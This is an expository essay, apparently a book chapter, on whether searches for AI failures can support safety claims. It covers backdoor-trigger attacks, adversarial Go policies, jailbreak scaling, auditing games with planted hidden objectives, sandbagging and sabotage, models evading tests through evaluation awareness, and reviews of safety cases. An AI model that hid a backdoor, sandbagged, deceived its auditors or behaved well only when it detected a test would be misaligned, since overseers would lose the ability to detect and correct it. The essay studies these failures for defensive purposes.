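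Attacking several layers can help because the 100 signals may feed into a single signal in a later layer, where a change of 1 is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from attacking four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the size of the change, than from attacking one.

The search can miss even a failure inside the bound. If a signal has no effect on the later layers until it passes 0.5, the gradient at 0 is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, as with the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. If the trainer obfuscated the trigger, the model might have no single signal for it and no useful gradient at any layer. The proofs about undetectable backdoors make it unlikely that any general method would work against such a trainer.

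Models that nobody has sabotaged this way may be easier to deal with. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pre-training to switch language when they saw a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The two groups shared three to six heads, depending on the model. If triggers generally work through parts of the network that ordinary text also uses, an attack on those parts has a reasonable chance of setting off the hidden behaviour. However, these models also switch language without a trigger, and a rule about RSA-2048 might depend on parts of the network that ordinary text doesn't use.

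The developer of the file assistant can check which kinds of trigger a given ε would expose by planting triggers in copies of the assistant. One copy might delete folders when it sees a password, another when ten separate words all appear, and a third when two numbers in the prompt multiply to a chosen product. A colleague who does not know the triggers then attacks each copy's activations, gradually raising ε and recording the value at which deletions begin. If the password copy fails at ε = 2 and the multiplication copy only at ε = 15, then finding no deletions in the original assistant at ε = 6 is some evidence against simple passwords but almost none against a condition like Christiano's.

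## Whether a weaker searcher can vouch for a stronger system

The colleague who looks for planted triggers may be less capable than the assistant, and this will become more common as models improve. That raises the questions of whether a weak attacker can find failures in a strong system, and whether finding none is evidence that there are none.

### Beating a champion without playing well

Go is a good test of whether weak attackers can succeed, because skill at the game is easy to measure and the best programs are far stronger than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses it to look ahead. How well KataGo plays depends largely on the amount of search per move, counted in visits. At 4,096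 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. Wang and colleagues initialized the attacker with random weights and trained it in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

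One attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the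 attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. The ring attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs it had never played. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

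### New attacks on the repaired programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost nearly every game. After more training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against each defence.

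| Defence | Trick | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker that found this trick used 6% as much computation as KataGo.

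After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but new attackers had mixed results. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and another also failed when KataGo searched more. The ninth attacker in the series, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A tester with only the other two attackers might have concluded that extra search solved the problem.

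Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The team suggests that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust.

### When the target is more capable

Language models seem to show the opposite pattern. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because models with it often refuse to write attacks. They tried four attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts each, and used the best method's success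 rate for each pair.

Models with higher exam scores were better attackers, and scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues described this with log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, their median curve is

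d = logit(a) − logit(t)

logit(ASR) = 1.73d − 0.79.

When the scores are equal, d is 0 and the predicted attack success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. Panfilov and colleagues represented a human red-teamer with an assumed score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so d is −0.77 and the predicted rate is about 11%. For a target that scores 0.98, the predicted rate is about 2%.

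The curve therefore predicts that a weaker attacker will still find some failures, but fewer. An attacker with an 11% chance of success per request will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 similar requests. At 2%, it has about a one in three chance of failing on all 50, and a developer could then wrongly conclude that the system is not vulnerable.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores would predict, and the median curve leaves them out. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the early models' safety training was responsible. Three of them tend to refuse even harmless requests, and the fourth had probably received adversarial training. A target's robustness therefore depends on more than its ability.

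The forecast for human attackers is less certain than the curve. A person's exam score may be a poor guide to their skill at jailbreaking, and AISI's experts have so far broken every system they tested. The predictions are also very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the scale. Raising the target's score from 0.97 to 0.98 halves the predicted success rate, and a few errors in the exam's answer key could shift a score by that much.

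Newer models are not always harder to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, which faced a newer attacker. Fable 5.1 also answered 76% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 56% for Fable 5, which gave it more chances to give a harmful answer.

### How a weak attacker makes up the difference

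Much of the disagreement between the two sets of experiments comes from differences in what the attackers could do. The Go attackers trained against their target for a long time and could consult its network. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had 25 attempts and used general methods, with no training against the target. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not cover specially trained attackers, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer targets.

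Gradients help a weak attacker by giving it information about the target, which is how a short program could fool the digit classifier. Unlimited retries help because most targets do not retain information from earlier attacks, so even an attack that rarely works can succeed eventually. Special training can also turn an older model into a strong attacker. OpenAI built GPT-Red this way from the model that preceded GPT-5.6.

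An attacker as capable as the target may also make less effort. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes experiments in which models helped to attack themselves. The target was good at explaining why an attack had failed, because it still had the context of the attempt. When researchers asked it to write the next attack, it often refused or proposed a weaker one. The best results came from having the target explain the failure and a separate model write the attack, so a weak attacker can use some of the target's knowledge.

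### What it means to find nothing

How much an empty search should reassure a developer depends on its detection power, the chance that it would find a flaw of a given kind if the flaw were there. Suppose the developer of the file assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that it secretly deletes logs of its own mistakes. If the search has power w and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a flaw after an empty search is, by Bayes' rule,

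0.2 × (1 − w) / [0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.8].

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a flaw, and a search's power is its probability of finding that flaw if it exists. If a search with a power of 0.6 finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.08/0.88, or about 9%. With a power of 0.1, it falls only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. In both cases, the developer could truthfully report that a thorough search found no problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

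If the search also flags some sound models, the developer must multiply the 0.8 by the share of sound models the search clears. A search that flags 60% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%, because it is equally likely to clear either kind.

### Measuring detection power with planted flaws

Researchers can measure detection power by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, one team trained a model to exploit known errors in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Three of four investigating teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth, which didn't have that data,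 failed. An outsider who can only talk to a model might therefore be much less likely to find a flaw than the three successes suggest. With only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate also runs from 19% to 99%.

People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one agent that played the same hidden-objective game and another that held hundreds of conversations to look for ten planted behaviours. The first agent often fixated on its first idea, but pooling the findings of many runs helped.

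Three later studies varied the kind of flaw:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used four combinations of training methods, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two sound models.
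- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether a team could spot sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Two of their five models did this unless a password appeared.

| Planted flaw | Who searched | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Hidden objective | One AI agent | 13% of runs |
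| Hidden objective | Many agent runs, pooled | 42% |
| Ten assorted behaviours | AI agent | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench, easiest training | AI agent | 51% of runs |
| AuditBench, hardest training | AI agent | 22% of runs |
| Overt sabotage | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 models |
| Overt sabotage | Agent and researcher | 3 of 3 models |
| Sandbagging | Human team | 1 of 2 models |

The AuditBench figures are averages across the tools the agent used. Both rows cover the same planted behaviours and differ only in how the models were trained. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models but made the agent slightly worse on the hardest. The chance of detecting a flaw therefore depends on the kind of flaw and how it arose, as well as on the searcher.

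The AuditBench agent could also assume that every model had a planted behaviour, and it made ten guesses each time. Its success rate measures how often it named the behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that had none.

The sandbagging game shows that false accusations can be a serious problem. The other team had given the sound models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the investigators flagged all three sound models and one sandbagger, and cleared only the other sandbagger. The study covered ten models, including those in an easier trial game, and one team of investigators, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured detection rates.

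In the sabotage game, the agent had collected incriminating transcripts from all three saboteurs, but it lost the evidence against two of them when it summarised and averaged about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

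All these figures are for deliberately planted flaws, usually added in a short round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small part of a model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that develops throughout training. But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt when investigators got close.

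Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined how the training method affects such experiments. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. The team planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions that all had the intended bias. They also measured how closely each version otherwise resembled the original model.

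Among models with the dosage bias, those that kept more of their medical ability had more clues to the bias in their reasoning and internal activations, but among models with a gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability had fewer clues in their activations. Planting a flaw in a way that damages a model's other abilities can therefore make an audit look better or worse than it is. These are correlations, and Wang, Bau and Wallace do not show that the damage caused the difference. They recommend checking that a model organism still behaves like an ordinary model, and moving its weights part of the way back towards the original if it does not.

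A developer also rarely knows which kind of flaw to expect. Suppose the 20% chance of a flaw is split equally between easy flaws, which the search finds 60% of the time, and hard ones, which it finds 10% of the time. An empty search lowers the chance of an easy flaw from 10% to about 4%, but the chance of a hard one only from 10% to about 9.7%. Repeating the search would mostly rule out more easy flaws. Planted flaws are most useful when they include some that the searchers are likely to miss. Even if the searchers find all ten of ten planted flaws, their chance of finding another flaw of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

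### Whether a capable target can hide

A stronger target might also notice the search and behave well until it is over. This is difficult in a large search if the target has to recognise every test. If it recognises 99.9% of tests and misbehaves in the rest, it has about a 12% chance of getting through 2,100 independent tests without misbehaving. Even if it does misbehave, someone still has to spot the bad transcript among thousands of others. A more cautious target would misbehave only when it was sure it wasn't being tested, and so might never misbehave during a test. Current models already show some evaluation awareness.

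The sandbaggers that Taylor and colleagues' team missed through prompting and reading transcripts had learned to imitate a weaker model. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task, however, brought every sandbagger to its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, but a developer can remove sandbagging this way without detecting it. The investigators could take their demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A developer whose newest model is the strongest available would have to find correct answers elsewhere, which may be hard for tasks that only the new model can do.

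*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how audits could mislead developers over several generations of systems. Suppose larger systems misbehave more often, but audits catch a shrinking share of the misbehaviour. The measured level of alignment can then stay roughly constant while the true level falls towards zero. This result follows from assuming that the failures audits never detect grow fastest, and the paper notes that the gap could close if detection improves with scale. A steady audit score is therefore reassuring only if the developer remeasures the audits' detection power for each generation.

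### Keeping the overseer ahead

Christiano proposes a method called amplification to avoid having a weaker overseer. He thinks much of the pessimism about making AI reliable comes from imagining models far smarter than the people who check them. In amplification, a person works with many copies of a model they already trust. The person divides a hard question into parts, gives the parts to the copies and combines the answers. The group is slower than a single model but should be able to answer harder questions. It then oversees the training of the next model, and once the person trusts that model, copies of it join the next group.

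To check whether the file assistant deleted a log honestly, one copy could reconstruct what the assistant had read, another could check the assistant's explanation against the disk, and a third could look for simpler ways to finish the job. The person would then decide based on their reports. A single copy might not finish these checks in the time the assistant took to act, but an overseer used only in training and testing can take much longer.

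Christiano describes the proposal as a hope. It depends on the group being smarter than the next model, which is doubtful for questions that do not divide neatly into parts. It also needs a trustworthy model to start with, and an error in one generation could pass to the next.

KataGo, which is trained in a similar way, gives a reason for caution. Its tree search runs the network many times and plays better than the network alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. This produced superhuman play but did not remove the ring weakness, and even 10 million visits per move did not reliably prevent the attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that practising only against an equally strong copy of itself kept KataGo from exploring such positions. Copies of one model that check their successor could likewise share a blind spot, however many there are. A developer could add models from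 other companies to the group, or a weak attacker trained only to win.

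## Judging a safety claim that rests on a search

Any searchers the developer of the file assistant chooses can report only what they tried and what happened, such as "ten testers attacked the assistant for a month and never got it to delete a file". To release the assistant, the developer needs a claim about the future, such as "strangers will rarely manage to delete our customers' files". The search supports that claim only if several other premises hold.

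Engineers call the full argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harm, and in a control case, that safeguards will prevent it. A search can support either. If testers can't get useful help with a biological weapon even from a version of the model without safety training, that supports an inability case. If they can, the developer has to show that the safeguards will stop outsiders from getting the same help.

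### Premises to look for

A reader can check whether a case that rests on a search explains:

- what counts as a failure, and who or what judged the outputs
- why the threat model fits, including why real attackers won't have more access or patience than the testers had
- how much effort the searchers made, and whether they were still finding more failures when they stopped
- the search's detection power, measured with planted flaws
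- which attacks the developer withheld from training
- how much risk remains, and which assumptions that estimate depends on
- what would call for a new search, such as a new model version, a new tool or a newly published attack

The better of the two claims that the file assistant's developer drafted earlier defines the failure and states the threat model and the effort. The developer could add:

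> A separate team planted 12 flaws in copies of the assistant, and our testers found 9. We kept all forged error messages out of training, and none of them worked in testing. With 95% confidence, similar testers would break fewer than 0.6% of similar jobs within 200 attempts each. We will search again within three months, or sooner if the model or its tools change or someone publishes a new kind of attack.

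The 0.6% comes from applying the rule of three to the 500 jobs. The developer can't apply it to all 100,000 attempts, because 200 attempts on the same job are not independent. The three missed flaws show that the 0.6% covers only failures these testers can find.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete safety argument for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

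Experts first write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts during the test, since that would interrupt the search. It adds the time a real user would lose to each ban. A second red team measures this time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines and extends the curves to get E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

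The next step turns that time into risk. Suppose novices make *a* attempts a year, each success does damage D, f(t) describes how long attempts last, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Then

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice with the unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

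p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The risk the assistant adds is the annual risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, nine lasting 60 days and one lasting 240 days. The red team finds that every day of useful work requires another three days of evading safeguards, so a 60-day attempt yields only 15 days of useful work.

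| | No assistant | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 60 days | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success in 240 days | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.019 | 0.28 | 0.038 |

The assistant adds about one successful attack every 53 years with safeguards (0.019 a year), compared with about one every four years without them. A developer whose limit is one extra attack in 50 years could release the safeguarded version.

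The red team keeps searching after release, and may use jailbreaks it finds online or buys on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested that deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack.

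### Where that argument could fail

Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any errors overstate the risk. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, they earn bonuses for success, and they own no shares in the company. The developer trains on their attacks only through the routine patching that real users would also face, so that the safeguards don't overfit to them.

However, the estimate depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure. If a novice with the unprotected model has a 1% rather than a 0.2% chance of success after 15 days, the safeguarded assistant adds one attack every 11 years instead of every 53, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

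The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay in place, but they can lapse without anyone attacking them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in the red-team exercise as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues defended this in 2025 partly on the grounds that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through testing, and that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. Both points need new evidence now that models can often recognise tests and have broken into real companies' systems. Their other reason, that even a misaligned model is unlikely to have the goal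 of helping novices build weapons, has held up better. It supports a safety case about misuse, but not one about whether the model itself is misaligned.

The month's grace period helps only against slow harms. The file assistant can delete a folder within seconds of reading one email, so its developer would need backups or a very low failure rate from the first day. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open problem.

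### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment in Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as of 15 July. It first claims that these models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic infers that severe misalignment would probably have shown up, and concludes that it is unlikely because none has.

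The first claim therefore determines how much the audits are worth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and an audit would catch this 80% of the time if the model can't hide it but only 5% of the time if it can. A clean audit lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.6% if there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide, but only to 6% if there is a 50% chance. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that the model has stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes.

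In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

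METR thus reached the same conclusion as Anthropic largely through an inability argument. The search for misalignment contributes little to that argument, which stops holding as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic's next assessment could look equally reassuring after the risk has risen.

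METR had raised similar doubts about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It agreed that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from the audit. The main evidence for the limits of the model's capabilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR also said it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use with no major incident, which is evidence from deployment rather than from the search.

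The March review also found that Anthropic had never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave in the audit to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a developer can call any new misconduct minor after seeing it. The file assistant's developer could avoid this by deciding before the audit that, for example, one deliberately deleted log will stop the release.

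Outsiders can check more in some cases than in others. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the November assessment, METR had much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement because they can't see most of that evidence.

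Access can also change a reviewer's conclusion. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing such claims is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

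### Objections to relying on search at all

Some critics doubt that better safety cases of this kind would be enough for very capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave one reason in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. He expects trained networks to contain "weird squiggles", places where they depart from their developers' intentions on inputs that look ordinary. He argues that more computing power won't remove them all, and that a powerful system will reach them because it pursues its goals through unusual actions, which create unusual situations. A method that worked on weaker systems may therefore fail on the first dangerous one. Engineers usually need several attempts to get a complicated method working, but a failed attempt here could be fatal.

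Yudkowsky saw some value in research on adversarial examples, and would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of the subject, $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively.

Christiano replied that developers can keep training on the strange inputs a system generates, so ordinary errors on new inputs needn't accumulate. The hard part is avoiding errors that nobody can recover from, even in the laboratory. To avoid them, a model only has to stay well clear of irreversible harm, not match its developers' intentions exactly, and Christiano hopes this leaves a wide margin for error. The two disagree about whether training can reliably produce such caution in a system much more capable than a person.

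John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more concerned with problems that produce no visible failure. Engineers normally build something, look for problems, fix them and repeat. Wentworth argued in 2022 that where this cycle works, things will probably turn out well anyway, so most of the danger lies where it doesn't. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI for plans for a cheap fusion generator. The generator works in every test, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Adding more attackers to a search would not help if none of them would recognise the problem.

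Defenders can answer that nobody knows in advance which problems are invisible. The hacking incidents of 2026 went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for weeks or months before a search found them. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after the recent incidents to improve safety. Finding these failures while the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe gave the companies a chance to change course. Wentworth's argument still applies to problems that nobody could detect by reading the records.

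Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that adversarial training might succeed, since an attacker with enough information about the model might find every way it could fail catastrophically. But Shah thinks it would be very hard to "knowably" meet that standard, because the developer would need a strong argument that the attacker had missed nothing. Shah nevertheless supported more work on such methods because they remove some failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later paper with Shah as first author, sets the more modest goal of showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low.

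The most common defence of empirical work is that no proof is available for a large language model, so a developer who ignores searches must rely on even weaker evidence. This is persuasive if somebody is going to release the system anyway, but it doesn't answer critics who would rather nobody built it and who see the lack of a proof as a reason to stop. In *The Problem*, for example, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response.

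A researcher can work on current models without being optimistic about later ones. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but remained very worried about future ones.

### What measurement could settle

Part of Yudkowsky's objection is a prediction about how well results carry over from one model to the next. METR thought that even between neighbouring versions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the changes might be large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Developers could test the prediction by publishing forecasts of a new model's audit results before training it. The objection would be weaker after a run of accurate forecasts and stronger after repeated surprises. But forecasts about harmless models can't directly test whether results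 will carry over to the first model capable of irreversible harm.

Christiano also made a testable prediction that, with enough data and a large enough network, adversarial training should make an image classifier robust to small changes. The experiments with Go programs are a discouraging comparison because new attackers still won after nine rounds of retraining, although many more rounds might have helped.

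The problem Wentworth raises can also be partly measured. Planting flaws shows how often searchers overlook a problem that somebody else knows about. Two independent teams can also estimate how many failures both have missed. If one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's failures. It has probably found about half of all the failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. If some are harder for both teams, the estimate will be too low, and it leaves out failures that neither team can recognise.

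Shah's objection is the hardest to settle by measurement, because the developer would have to measure how well the search finds kinds of failure nobody has imagined. A good record after release provides evidence about common failures but little about rare catastrophes.
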